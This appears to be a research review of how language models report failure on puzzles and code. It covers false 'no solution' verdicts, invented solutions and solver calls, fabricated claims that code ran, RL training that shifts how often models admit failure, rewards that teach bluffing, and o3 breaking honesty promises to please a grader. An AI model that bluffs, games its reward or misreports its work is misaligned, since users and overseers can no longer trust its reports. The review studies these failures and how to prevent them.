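A model's explanation may fail to support its answer even when the answer is right. Maiya and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, to solve and explain 20 of their 6×6 Sudokus. It solved 13. For each puzzle, two of three evaluators judged whether the explanation justified the solution. Of their 40 ratings, two were "yes", 21 were "maybe" and 17 were "no". With only two "yes" ratings, at least 11 of the 13 correct solutions had an explanation that neither evaluator rated "yes".

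The evaluators said that o1-preview often placed a digit correctly without giving a reason. This fits the idea that the model found the solution one way and then composed an explanation separately. It could also have solved the puzzle by sound deductions and described them badly. The evaluators were members of the project and saw few explanations, but ratings this low are unlikely to be due to chance in which explanations they saw.

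Stechly and colleagues found a similar gap between GPT-4's verdicts and its calculations in the Game of 24. They asked it to calculate the value of an expression and then decide whether the expression was correct. For 1,000 random expressions, GPT-4 gave the right verdict 95.5% of the time but the right value only 48.8% of the time. A miscalculated value usually still differs from 24, so GPT-4 can correctly reject an expression despite getting its value wrong. When the prompt asked only for the value and did not mention 24, GPT-4 got 60.3% right, so its written calculations depended partly on what else the prompt asked for.

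### What transcripts cannot show

A written check may have little effect on the answer that follows it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested this by slightly changing the numbers in one step of a model's reasoning and asking for an immediate answer. They measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed, first with the earlier steps intact and then with those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

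```
score = (|change, earlier steps intact| + |change, earlier steps altered|) / 2
```

For nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote on a set of mathematics problems, and about 35% of those Kimi-K2.6 wrote, changing the step moved the probability of the answer by no more than half a percentage point on average. Some of these steps were checks of the model's own work. In one example, a check contained the correct calculation, but the model used the altered numbers instead and reached a wrong answer.

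A low score does not prove that the model failed to check its answer, because a real check that finds no error should leave the answer unchanged. The score also measures only a step's effect on the answer, so a check could score low and still determine whether the model calls a Sudoku grid valid.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found more evidence that some of the text a model writes doesn't affect its answer. They used the internal activations of nine models to estimate when each had settled on an answer. The models often continued to write what looked like reasoning afterwards, and replacing some of this later text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. However, the method tracks the probability of the correct answer, so we can learn little from it about what a model writes after settling on a wrong one.

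A claim to have run a program is easier to test, because a real run leaves a record. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched models' responses for statements that a computation had run and returned a result. Two experts confirmed that ten responses described runs that had not happened. Because the search relied on particular wording, it doesn't show how often models invent runs.

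When a model works without tools, there are no recorded tool calls to compare with its claim "I have checked every column." The model may write this without comparing any digits, because it has learned to end puzzle solutions that way. If the claim is false, it would then be a confabulation rather than a lie.

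## What do models say when a puzzle has no solution?

Models sometimes offer solutions to impossible puzzles and sometimes call solvable puzzles impossible. Which mistake is more common depends on the model, the puzzle and the prompt. In one 2026 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% of impossible matching puzzles right when the prompt told it how to report that no solution existed, and none when the prompt left this out. But with that instruction, it failed to give a proper matching for 60% of the solvable puzzles.

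### Why "no solution" is hard to check

A proposed solution is its own certificate, but a claim that none exists needs a proof, which may be very long.

Some puzzles can be proved impossible with a short argument, without trying any arrangements. Suppose someone removes two opposite corners from an 8×8 chessboard and asks for the remaining 62 squares to be covered with 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, which makes the tiling impossible.

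Logic formulas rarely have such a shortcut. This one is small enough to refute by hand:

```
x or y
x or not y
not x or y
not x or not y
```

The first two clauses force x to be true, whatever y is, and the last two force it to be false, so no assignment works. For larger formulas, a SAT solver can record a chain of such deductions, called a proof trace, and a separate program can check each step. A trace can run to millions of steps, and no known method of proof keeps it short for every formula. Even for the chessboard puzzle, the number of steps grows exponentially with the width of the board if a solver treats the puzzle as a formula and uses only deductions like those above, because these give it no efficient way to count the colours.

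When a model answers that a puzzle has no solution but gives no proof, researchers usually check the answer against the result of a solver they ran on each puzzle beforehand.

| The model's statement | Solvable puzzle | Impossible puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a solution | Valid or invalid, as the checker decides | Always invalid |
| "No solution exists" | False | True, though the reasoning may be wrong |
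| "I could not find a solution" | Discloses a failure | Accurate, but leaves the question open |

The "claimed contradiction" replies in *Sudoku-Bench* were false claims of impossibility, because every puzzle in that test had a solution.

### Calling a solvable puzzle impossible

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, tested GPT-4 Turbo and five other models, all now several generations old, on random SAT formulas with up to ten variables. GPT-4 Turbo was better at recognising unsatisfiable formulas than the other models, which mostly failed. But its accuracy in supplying assignments for satisfiable formulas fell to about 10% in the hardest range, at around 4.3 clauses per variable.

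Hazra and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have judged some formulas partly by their length. A random formula with ten variables and 20 clauses has about 71 satisfying assignments on average, but with 110 clauses, fewer than one formula in 2,000 has any. A model that called every long formula impossible would therefore often be right without finding a contradiction.

One published reply is presented as an example of GPT-4 declaring a formula unsatisfiable because it looked too complex. GPT-4 set one variable, wrote that solving the formula by hand was unfeasible, and returned an empty dictionary, the output that the prompt reserved for unsatisfiable formulas. But it also wrote that the answer "cannot be determined" without an algorithm. The required format turned this admission of failure into a claim that no solution existed. A program that read only the dictionary would have marked the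 reply correct if the formula was unsatisfiable.

*Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) tested six models on graph-colouring puzzles with four to eight points. On the eight-point puzzles, which allowed four colours, even the reasoning models o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 erred mostly by claiming that no colouring existed when one did. O1-mini made few errors on the impossible puzzles and DeepSeek-R1 made almost none, so the larger number of solvable puzzles in the set (306, against 194 impossible ones) does not explain the pattern.

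The models made these errors most often on puzzles that a simple program, which coloured one point at a time and never revisited its choices, often failed to solve. On the hardest group, in the mathematical wording, o1-mini was wrong about 16% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 10.5%. Heyman and Zylberberg concluded that the models were poor at exploring alternatives. In their later paper, however, they reported evidence that this was not the real cause, and traced many of the errors to the invented links described earlier.

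The low error rates on impossible graphs are less impressive than they look. Nearly all the impossible eight-point graphs contained five points that were all linked to one another, which proves that four colours are not enough as briefly as the chessboard proof does. DeepSeek-R1 did worse on some seven-point puzzles that were presented as a story about friends' shirts and were impossible for less obvious reasons.

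Heyman and Zylberberg also tested two prompts on the four models without reasoning training. One asked whether a colouring was possible, and the other told the model to colour the graph or say that this was impossible. Where the results clearly differed, the models tended to do worse on impossible puzzles with the second prompt. Both prompts mentioned that the puzzle might be impossible, so the difference came only from the emphasis.

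One model, Llama 3.1 405B, declined to give a definite answer in about 1.5% of its replies to seven-point puzzles in the mathematical wording, usually because of the puzzle's complexity. The researchers counted these replies as neither right nor wrong, which keeps admissions of failure separate from false claims.

### Inventing a solution to an impossible formula

On larger SAT formulas, most models have the opposite bias. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on random formulas with 75 variables. Most called nearly every formula satisfiable, even at five or more clauses per variable, where almost none are. GPT-5 called fewer formulas satisfiable as they grew longer, but the drop came later and more gradually than it should have.

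Accuracy on such a test depends heavily on the mix of formulas. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets nearly everything right on short formulas and nearly everything wrong on long ones. To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues built matched pairs. They took an unsatisfiable formula and made a small edit, such as negating one variable in one clause or deleting a clause, that made it satisfiable. The two formulas look almost identical, so length gives no clue. A model gets credit only if it judges both correctly:

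```
pair score = pairs with both verdicts right / all pairs
```

Always answering "satisfiable" gives an accuracy of 50% but a pair score of 0. Tossing a coin gives the same accuracy and a pair score of 25%. A model that ignores the formula and answers "satisfiable" nine times in ten would also have an accuracy of 50%, but a pair score of only 9% (0.9 × 0.1).

With 25 or more variables, models without reasoning training typically had accuracies near 50% and pair scores below 20%. Those pair scores are lower than random guessing would produce, which suggests that the models habitually gave the same verdict. GPT-5 had a pair score of 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, but only about a fifth of its 50-variable runs finished.

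Two other benchmarks report satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases separately. *SATBench* (2025) turns formulas into story puzzles, and *The Tell-Tale Trace* uses formulas of increasing complexity.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, satisfiable | Accuracy, unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | *SATBench*, hard puzzles | 51.4% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek-Distill 7B | *SATBench*, hard puzzles | 20.4% | 42.1% |
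| Llama 3 70B | *The Tell-Tale Trace*, "frontier" levels | 52.6% | 15.9% |

Llama 3 70B wrongly called 80% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable, and did so more often when the prompt's framing added pressure. The two smaller models' results are harder to interpret because each model did worse than guessing on average across both kinds of puzzle. Some of their errors were therefore probably missing or unreadable verdicts.

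Newer models make fewer mistakes of either kind. In *SAT-RL* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0% on 525 test problems, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 97.2% after training with symbolic solvers. If half the problems in a test are impossible, a model that scores 93% is wrong on at most 14% of the impossible problems and at most 14% of the solvable ones. That rules out an extreme bias, but all of the model's mistakes could still be on one kind of problem.

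Some models also make up evidence for their verdicts. *SATQuest* found that on very complex formulas, models often invented calls to a solver. Zhang and colleagues asked models to report how many decisions and backtracking steps they had needed. A real solver needs far more of both on the hardest formulas, but the models' numbers mostly stayed low or varied erratically. A model's account of its search, even a detailed one, therefore can't replace a proof trace.

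### Puzzles with and without a way to answer "none"

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests how much a model's verdict depends on the prompt, using three kinds of puzzle that sometimes have no solution. In two of them, members of two groups, such as workers and employers, rank each other, with ties allowed, and the solver must pair them up.

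A matching is super stable if no worker and employer from different pairs like each other at least as much as their assigned partners. If two workers and two employers are all indifferent, every matching leaves such a pair, so no super stable matching exists. Strong stability is looser because such a pair rules out a matching only if at least one of the two would be strictly better off. In the third puzzle, people must exchange houses so that no group could do better by trading its original houses among its own members. Fast algorithms can decide whether each of these puzzles has a solution, so computational hardness does not explain the models' failures.

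The researchers tested each kind of puzzle at two sizes, with 10 or 30 members per group, using 30 solvable and 30 impossible cases at each size. They used two prompts, only one of which included an instruction to return an empty pair of braces if no solution existed. The table shows the results for super stable matchings with 10 members per group.

| Model | Impossible cases marked correct, with the instruction | Impossible cases marked correct, without it | Solvable cases with no proper matching returned, with the instruction |
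|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 87% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 50% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 0% | 13% |

Without the instruction, Gemini's score on impossible cases fell to zero both here and for strong stability, where it had been 70%. Claude's score on the larger super stable puzzles fell from 53% to zero.

Much of the models' apparent skill with the instruction came from answering "none" often, whether or not the puzzle had a solution. Gemini answered "none" for 22 of the 30 impossible cases, but also for 18 of the 30 solvable ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the counts were 26 and 24. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Only GPT-5.2 clearly distinguished impossible cases from solvable ones.

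GPT-5.2 lost this ability on the larger super stable puzzles. With the instruction, it answered 97% of the impossible cases correctly but returned no proper matching for 93% of the solvable ones. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that contradictions may be easier to spot in larger puzzles. The results on solvable cases favour a simpler explanation, that GPT-5.2 gave up on most puzzles of this size and returned "none".

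The scores without the instruction also overstate how often the models recognised that a case was impossible. For those prompts, the researchers marked a reply to an impossible case as correct unless it was a proper matching or had timed out, so a garbled matching scored the same as a clear statement that no proper matching existed. In GPT-5.2's explanations across all three puzzles, they found no explicit claims of impossibility in 180 replies to impossible cases without the instruction, and 109 in 180 replies with it.

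Some of those 109 replies included short proofs. In one house puzzle, GPT-5.2 argued that any acceptable exchange would have to give the same house to two people. Every puzzle in this group was impossible, so all 109 verdicts were bound to be correct. The researchers did not check the logic of each argument, so the correct verdicts do not show that the proofs were sound.

The "none" option worked better when models only had to choose from a short list of proposed solutions. No model picked "none of the above" when the list contained a right answer. When the list had no right answer, GPT-5.2, Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B picked it 56% to 61% of the time, while Claude picked it 3% of the time. "None of the above" is a much weaker claim than "no solution exists", since a model can justify it by finding one fault in each of four or five candidates.

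A false "none" can also prevent a model from correcting its mistake. In another experiment, the researchers pointed out a fault in each wrong solution and let GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B try again up to twice. This helped considerably with house exchanges but hardly at all with matchings, because the models tended to answer "none" on their first attempt, leaving no matching to criticise.

Being able to write and run code helped with small puzzles. With ten members per group, GPT-5.2 solved all the solvable cases and identified all the impossible ones. When a standard algorithm failed, it searched every possible arrangement (about 3.6 million). If the program is correct and such a search finds no solution, that proves the puzzle is impossible. With 50 members per group, GPT-5.2 solved none of the ten solvable matching puzzles. Most runs timed out, and the rest wrongly reported that no matching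 existed.

### Testing both kinds of puzzle with several prompts

A fair test needs both solvable and impossible puzzles, matched in length and appearance, with separate error rates for each kind. A model that always answered "none" would get a perfect score if every puzzle were impossible, and a test with only solvable puzzles could not show whether models invent solutions to impossible ones.

A test of how models handle unsolvable puzzles needs several prompts, because different prompts measure different things. A prompt that mentions impossibility tests whether a model can recognise it when prompted to consider it. A prompt that only asks for a solution is closer to ordinary use, where someone planning a rota may not know that the rules conflict. If a model detects impossible puzzles only with the first prompt, its users may still receive invented solutions.

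Hazra, Heyman, Zhang, Hosseini and their colleagues all gave models a way to report that no solution existed, but none of their standard prompts offered "I could not find a solution" as a separate answer. Adding that option would let a model report that it had failed to find a solution without claiming anything about whether one exists. For impossible puzzles with short proofs, researchers could also ask for the proof and check it. Checking matters in training too, because a model can get a reward for an unchecked "impossible" verdict by guessing.

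## Does rewarding correct answers change what models say when they fail?

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it much more or much less likely to admit its failures, and small chance differences in training can determine which. Feng and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times with the same method. The resulting models solved similar shares of a set of Countdown puzzles, from 34.0% to 49.0%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The average share admitted changed little, from 67.7% before this training to 62.8% after it.

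### The gap in the reward

The plain form of RLVR scores only the answer, so a failed attempt earns nothing whether it ends with an admission or a false success claim. (A reward that also pays for unproved verdicts, such as "this puzzle is impossible", creates a different incentive.)

Several writers have argued that rewarding correct answers pushes models towards unearned confidence. The MIT EECS article *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* points out that a lucky guess earns as much as careful reasoning, and argues that this trains models to answer every question confidently. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models often refuse far less after RLVR. According to *Know When You’re Wrong* (2026), GRPO and similar methods make models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning leaves their confidence well calibrated.

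However, these claims are about refusals and confidence. A model could stop refusing hard puzzles and still admit when an attempt fails, so researchers have to measure these admissions separately.

### Training the same model 20 times

Feng and colleagues used Countdown for most of their experiments. They also used a shortest-path task on small grids with some cells blocked. Every grid had a solution, and a route that reached the goal but was longer than necessary counted as a failure.

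The starting model first had to learn to report failures, so the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 Countdown examples (865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports). To make each failure report, they gave a model a puzzle with an unreachable target, stopped its search after at least eight attempts, kept a near miss, and added a short ending that accurately reported the failure.

They then trained the model for 300 steps, rewarding only success. At each step, the model made eight attempts at each of four puzzles. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Like several recent training recipes, it had no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

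Of the 20 trained models, ten admitted failure more often than the starting model and ten less often. The standard deviation of the models' admission rates rose from 6 percentage points at step 15 to 18.5 at step 300, while that of their solve rates was 4.7 points by then. A model's rank by admission rate halfway through training was only weakly correlated with its final rank (0.14), and models that solved more puzzles were neither more nor less likely to admit failure.

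The pattern recurred in other settings, although less cleanly in the larger models:

| Model and task | Runs | Failures admitted | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| OLMo-2 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Countdown | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% |
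| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown, with PPO | 8 | 67–81% | 23–26% |

On the shortest-path task, the starting model admitted failure in 9 of 75 test replies, but one trained model admitted 99% of its failures without ever being rewarded for it. The 32B model was not fine-tuned on failure reports and admitted failures only because the prompt told it to, so the variation does not depend on such fine-tuning. But the solve rates of the 7B and 32B models also varied widely, which makes it harder to separate changes in reporting from changes in ability. The models in the last row were trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. They showed a smaller spread but also solved fewer puzzles, so the algorithm may not be the reason.

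After GRPO training, the 1.5B models made false success claims in 9% to 28% of their completed failures. For the 7B models, the rate ranged from 2% to 59% between runs of the same method. Among the 1.5B models, silent failures varied more than false claims, from none to 51%. These figures cover only the end of training, so they do not show whether the reward made false claims more or less common on average.

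The average admission rate was also stable only for the 1.5B model at step 300. At 7B, the average probably fell, since models that the researchers held close to the starting model ended at 80% and the others at 32%. Longer training may also lower the rate. Feng and colleagues continued three of the 1.5B runs to step 600, where the models admitted 4%, 0% and 0% of their failures according to the main keyword detector, and 10% to 22% according to a broader one. Five 7B runs still ranged from 0% to 92% at step 600. These long runs are too few to show whether admissions eventually disappear or keep fluctuating.

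### How small differences grow

Two training runs usually differ in many ways at once, such as the order of the puzzles and the random sampling of the model's text. Feng and colleagues changed one thing at a time to find out how small a difference could matter.

The smallest change affected only rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. A GPU can process a batch of 32 attempts all at once, or in smaller portions whose results it then adds up. In exact arithmetic, both methods would give the same result. The researchers tried six ways of dividing the batch, with the same random seed and puzzles. The resulting models admitted from 19% to 85% of their failures and solved from 33% to 46% of the puzzles. When the researchers repeated a run without changing the division, all five repeats matched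 exactly. Switching to another type of GPU changed the admission rate from 79% to 20%.

A rounding error can have such an effect because the model learns from its own text. The error changes the model's parameters only slightly at first, but eventually it leads the model to write a different word in some attempt. That attempt may then earn a different reward, which changes the next update, and so on. The solve rate is less sensitive because the reward keeps pushing every run towards solving more puzzles, while nothing comparable corrects the admission rate when it drifts.

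The share of failures that the final model admits can also remain unsettled until late in training. In a second test, the researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150, including the model and the order of future puzzles, and continued it ten times with different random sampling of the model's text. The ten final models admitted from 11% to 88% of their failures. This was the widest range in eight such tests, four of which tracked a neutral phrase instead of an admission. The median standard deviation was 10 percentage points. Even from a state saved at step 240, with 60 steps left, one set of continuations ranged from 18% to 53%.

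Reinforcement learning can also change how often a model uses phrases other than admissions. Feng and colleagues trained a model to write "Thanks for the question." in half of its replies, whether or not the answer was right. After reinforcement learning, the share of replies with this phrase ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs. They then added a marker, A or B, to each prompt and fine-tuned the model to write the phrase only when the marker was A. At the end of training, 19 of 20 models followed this rule perfectly.

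The marker experiment suggests that a behaviour survives better if something in the prompt clearly determines when it should occur. An admission of failure can't have such a marker, because the model has to use its own answer, not the prompt, to work out whether it failed.

### Checking, starting a report and finishing it

To admit a failure, a model must check its answer, begin a report and then complete it. Feng and colleagues found that models can fail at different stages.

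On small Sudoku-like grids, models seldom checked their answers properly unless their training included examples of checking. With such examples, a model could propose a grid, look through its entries, find a repeated digit, and conclude, "The check shows my grid is wrong." This result comes only from these grids, where the rules are easy to test one at a time.

In Countdown, most models reached a point where they could report failure, but they differed in what they wrote next. The researchers cut off failed replies right after the last attempt and let the models continue. In the main group of models, the average rate of admitting failure was 71% for the original endings and 76% when the models simply restarted from the cut. It rose to 83% when the researchers inserted a paragraph break, because every failure report in the fine-tuning examples had begun with a new paragraph. The break also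 reduced the standard deviation between models to 6.9 points, from 15.6 for the original endings.

Adding a message that the verifier had found the answer wrong raised the rate by another 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. Supplying the first two words of the report raised the rate by about 14 points on average across the models tested, compared with the paragraph break alone. In a similar test, two 7B models that had rarely admitted failure did so in 97% and 100% of continuations once they were given enough of the opening.

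An admission of failure after the words "I was" does not show that a model had already detected the failure, because it may be completing a familiar sentence without having checked its answer. The weak effect of the verifier's message is more informative. It shows that evidence of failure does not reliably lead to an admission, at least when someone else inserts that evidence. A model might respond differently to an error it had found itself. The paragraph break is also an artificial cue, because the models would have produced one at that point less than 0.1% of the time.

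### Why honest reports get the blame

The reward ignores admissions of failure, but training still affects them because GRPO applies an attempt's score to all of its text. A failed attempt gets a negative score if others in its group succeed. If that attempt ends with "I was unable to find an exact solution", training makes that sentence less likely, along with the faulty arithmetic before it. Feng and colleagues examined 517 groups of attempts in which this could happen, and the effect worked against the admission in all of them.

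Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such side effects with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait that can be read directly from a reply, such as whether it contains an admission, one training step has this effect:

```
change in average trait = covariance(reweighting, trait)
```

The step multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor called the reweighting. If the step favours replies that have the trait, the trait becomes more common, even if the trait doesn't affect the reward.

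The equation was tested on a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a suggested answer in each prompt and a reward only for correct answers. When half of the suggestions were right, one of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. When 75% or 90% were right, two of three did. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes, but it accounts for each change after the fact and does not predict which runs will change.

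The equation describes admissions as a share of all replies, not as a share of failures. Suppose a model fails 60% of the time and two-thirds of its failed replies contain an admission, so that admissions appear in 40% of all replies. If a training step multiplies the probability of every successful reply by 1.15 and of every failed one by 0.9, admissions drop to 36% of all replies and failures drop to 54%, so two-thirds of failed replies still contain an admission.

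Penalizing failed attempts therefore lowers the share of failures that a model admits only if it suppresses admissions more than other ways of ending a failed attempt. This could well happen, because training also reinforces sentences like "Yes, that works" when they appear in successful attempts, while "I was unable to find an exact solution" appears almost only in failures.

Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by shielding the text of the report from the blame. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, the shielded models admitted 19 percentage points more of their failures on average. Larger experiments did not confirm the gain. In two Countdown experiments, with 15 and 20 pairs, the average differences were 5 and 4.5 points. An experiment with 20 pairs on the shortest-path task found essentially no difference. All three results were compatible with no effect. Shielding also did not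 reliably make the models more alike.

Another experiment removed the effect of negative scores on failed attempts. The models' admission rates still varied about as much, and the share of puzzles they solved was about 6 percentage points lower.

This makes sense if blame and random drift are separate influences. Blame works against admissions in every run, so it could explain a shared decline better than a rise in some runs and a fall in others. The phrase "Thanks for the question." was not consistently linked to failure, so it attracted no consistent blame, yet its frequency varied just as widely.

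The obvious alternative is to reward admissions of failure directly. In small experiments, this increased or restored them as long as the model still wrote some. If none of a model's attempts admits failure, the algorithm has no admission to reinforce.

### Holding failed attempts close to the starting model

Feng and colleagues had more success with a penalty they call failure-conditional anchoring. It discourages the model from drifting away from the starting model, but only in attempts that fail and are properly formatted. For each token in such an attempt, the penalty compares the probability that the starting model gives the token (q) with the probability that the current model gives it (p):

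```
penalty = 0.04 × (q/p − ln(q/p) − 1)
```

The training program adds up these penalties and divides the total by the fixed maximum number of tokens a batch could contain. The penalty for a token is zero if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge. The expression in brackets is about 0.31 if the current model has halved a token's probability and about 0.19 if it has doubled it. Successful attempts carry no penalty, so the penalty doesn't restrict what the model learns from them.

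The table shows how the models' failed attempts ended, with the average across runs followed by the range. A separate classifier sorted these endings, so the admission rates differ a little from the keyword detector's.

| Model | False success claims | Silent failures | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no anchoring | 18% (9–28%) | 14% (0–51%) | 69% (37–91%) |
| 1.5B, anchored | 18% (8–28%) | 10% (0–32%) | 72% (49–83%) |
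| 7B, no anchoring | 27% (2–59%) | 21% (0–46%) | 52% (4–94%) |
| 7B, anchored | 14% (3–28%) | 2% (0–6%) | 84% (71–97%) |

At 7B, anchoring roughly halved the rate of false claims among failures and almost eliminated silent failures. The anchored models also solved about 7 percentage points more of the test puzzles. However, false claims made up 89% of the failures they did not admit, compared with 60% for the models without anchoring.

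The 1.5B results were less encouraging. Anchoring cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 18.9 to 8.9 points, but it left the average false claim rate unchanged and lowered the solve rate by 6 points. On the shortest-path task, it cut the spread in the admission rate by about 70% and lowered the solve rate by 8 points.

Slower learning accounts for only part of the added consistency. Without anchoring, the 1.5B models reached about the same average solve rate at step 150 as the anchored ones did at step 300. The unanchored models' standard deviation at step 150 was 13.9 points, still well above the anchored models' 8.9.

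Anchoring only the 16 tokens around the start of the report had no detectable effect on the spread. Those tokens were under 2% of the total, so the penalty there may have been too weak to matter. Anchoring only the failed reasoning before the report worked about as well as anchoring the whole attempt, and reduced accuracy by about as much. Most of the models' drift occurred in the reasoning, which is also where they learn to solve puzzles. This may be why the smaller models lost accuracy as their reports became more consistent.

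In runs anchored for the first 150 steps, keeping the penalty on for the rest of training more than halved the later divergence but lowered the solve rate by about 4 points. Starting anchoring only at step 150 gave no clear benefit.

Anchoring preserves the starting model's behavior, so it can't make a model honest if fine-tuning had already taught that model to claim success. Feng and colleagues also cite preliminary work in which similar penalties made models' written reasoning less faithful on coding tasks that allowed cheating.

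### Would larger models behave the same way?

The most reliable evidence comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that had learned to report failures from a few hundred examples at most. This behavior may be easier to disrupt than a commercial model's habits, which come from much broader training. Some small models, including Gemma-2 2B, Phi-4 and a version of Qwen 1.5B trained on a reasoning model's output, did not show the same wide spread in how often they admitted failure. Phi-4 admitted failure at a consistently high rate, although its solve rate varied a lot. With only three runs per model, these tests could easily have missed a wide spread, but they suggest that the instability is not universal.

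A different process may matter more in larger models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents about the preferences of the grader, the program that sets the reward. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

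A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completed tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Breaking a promise is not the same as calling a wrong answer right. But if failure reports work similarly, a large model could report its failures consistently in every training run and still stop when its beliefs about the grader change.

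## When does a reward teach a model to bluff?

A reward can teach a model to bluff if it is given for a claim that the checker cannot test. Whether it does depends mainly on how the reward for that claim compares with the average reward for giving the honest answer and trying to prove it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives a rule for comparing the two under GRPO and tests it on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues' reward ignored admissions of failure, but here the reward is given for the false statement itself, so its effect is easier to predict.

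### A verdict that needs proof and one that does not

Suppose a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. If it answers "correct", tests can't confirm the answer, because they can only reveal bugs. So if the reward is based on tests, the model is rewarded for calling a buggy function "correct" whenever the tests miss the bug.

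One of the functions should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, a + (n − 1)d, but the buggy copy uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. If the first term is 1 and the step is 2, the fifth term should be 9. The buggy copy returns 7, so these inputs are a valid counterexample. Calling the buggy copy "correct" is a bluff and always earns a reward of b. Calling it "buggy" is an attempt, which earns r if the counterexample works and nothing if it fails.

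Bottman and Oblomkov made thousands of buggy programs, each by changing one spot in a working program. They had tests that exposed every bug but deliberately left those tests out of the reward, so each bug stands in for one that real tests would miss.

Their other main task uses Datalog, a simple logic language made of facts and rules. Here is a small instance of the same kind:

```
facts:  a, b
rules:  c if a and b
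        d if c
        e if f
goal:   d
```

The goal is derivable, since a and b give c, and c gives d. Changing the second rule to "d if f" makes d underivable. The certificate for "underivable" is a complete list of what the rules produce, here a, b and c. The checker confirms that no rule adds anything to the list and that the goal is not on it.

Both Datalog verdicts can have certificates, so training does not have to reward an unproved "derivable". Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded it on purpose, to recreate the problem seen with code in a setting where they could generate puzzles freely and check everything exactly.

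| Datalog answer | Code answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Derivable", with a valid proof | (no equivalent) | 1 |
| "Derivable", without a valid proof | "Correct" | b |
| "Underivable", with a valid list | "Buggy", with a working counterexample | r |
| "Underivable", with an invalid list | "Buggy", with a failed counterexample | 0 |

They define honesty as the share of underivable goals, or of buggy programs, for which the model gives the right verdict.

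### When does a bluff pay more than an attempt?

A bluff earns b every time. If a share p of the model's certificates are valid, an attempt earns r with probability p, or pr on average. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so the simplest prediction is:

```
honesty survives if  pr / b > 1
```

When p = 0.77 and b = 0.5, an attempt with r = 0.7 earns 0.539 on average. Its ratio to b is 1.08, so the model should stay honest. With r = 0.6, an attempt earns 0.462 and the ratio is 0.92, so the model should learn to bluff.

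Suppose a group of eight answers contains two bluffs and six attempts. With r = 0.7, the group's expected average is 0.529, so a bluff scores about 0.03 below it and an attempt about 0.01 above it. With r = 0.6, a bluff scores above the expected average and an attempt below it. The sizes of these differences depend on how many of the eight answers are bluffs, but in every mixed group the option with the higher average reward is expected to score above the group's average.

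This calculation assumes a version of GRPO that does not divide scores by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that, for one of their Datalog models, this division would lower the threshold to about pr/b = 0.77, where r equals b, but they did not train any models that way.

They measured p before training and then tried payoffs on both sides of the threshold. A run "survived" if the model ended at least 60% honest and "collapsed" if it ended at most 20% honest. The table shows the ratios closest to the threshold at which all runs with a checker had the same outcome. The "sharpened" models had extra training that rewarded only valid certificates, which raised p.

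| Starting model | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, code | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, code | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |

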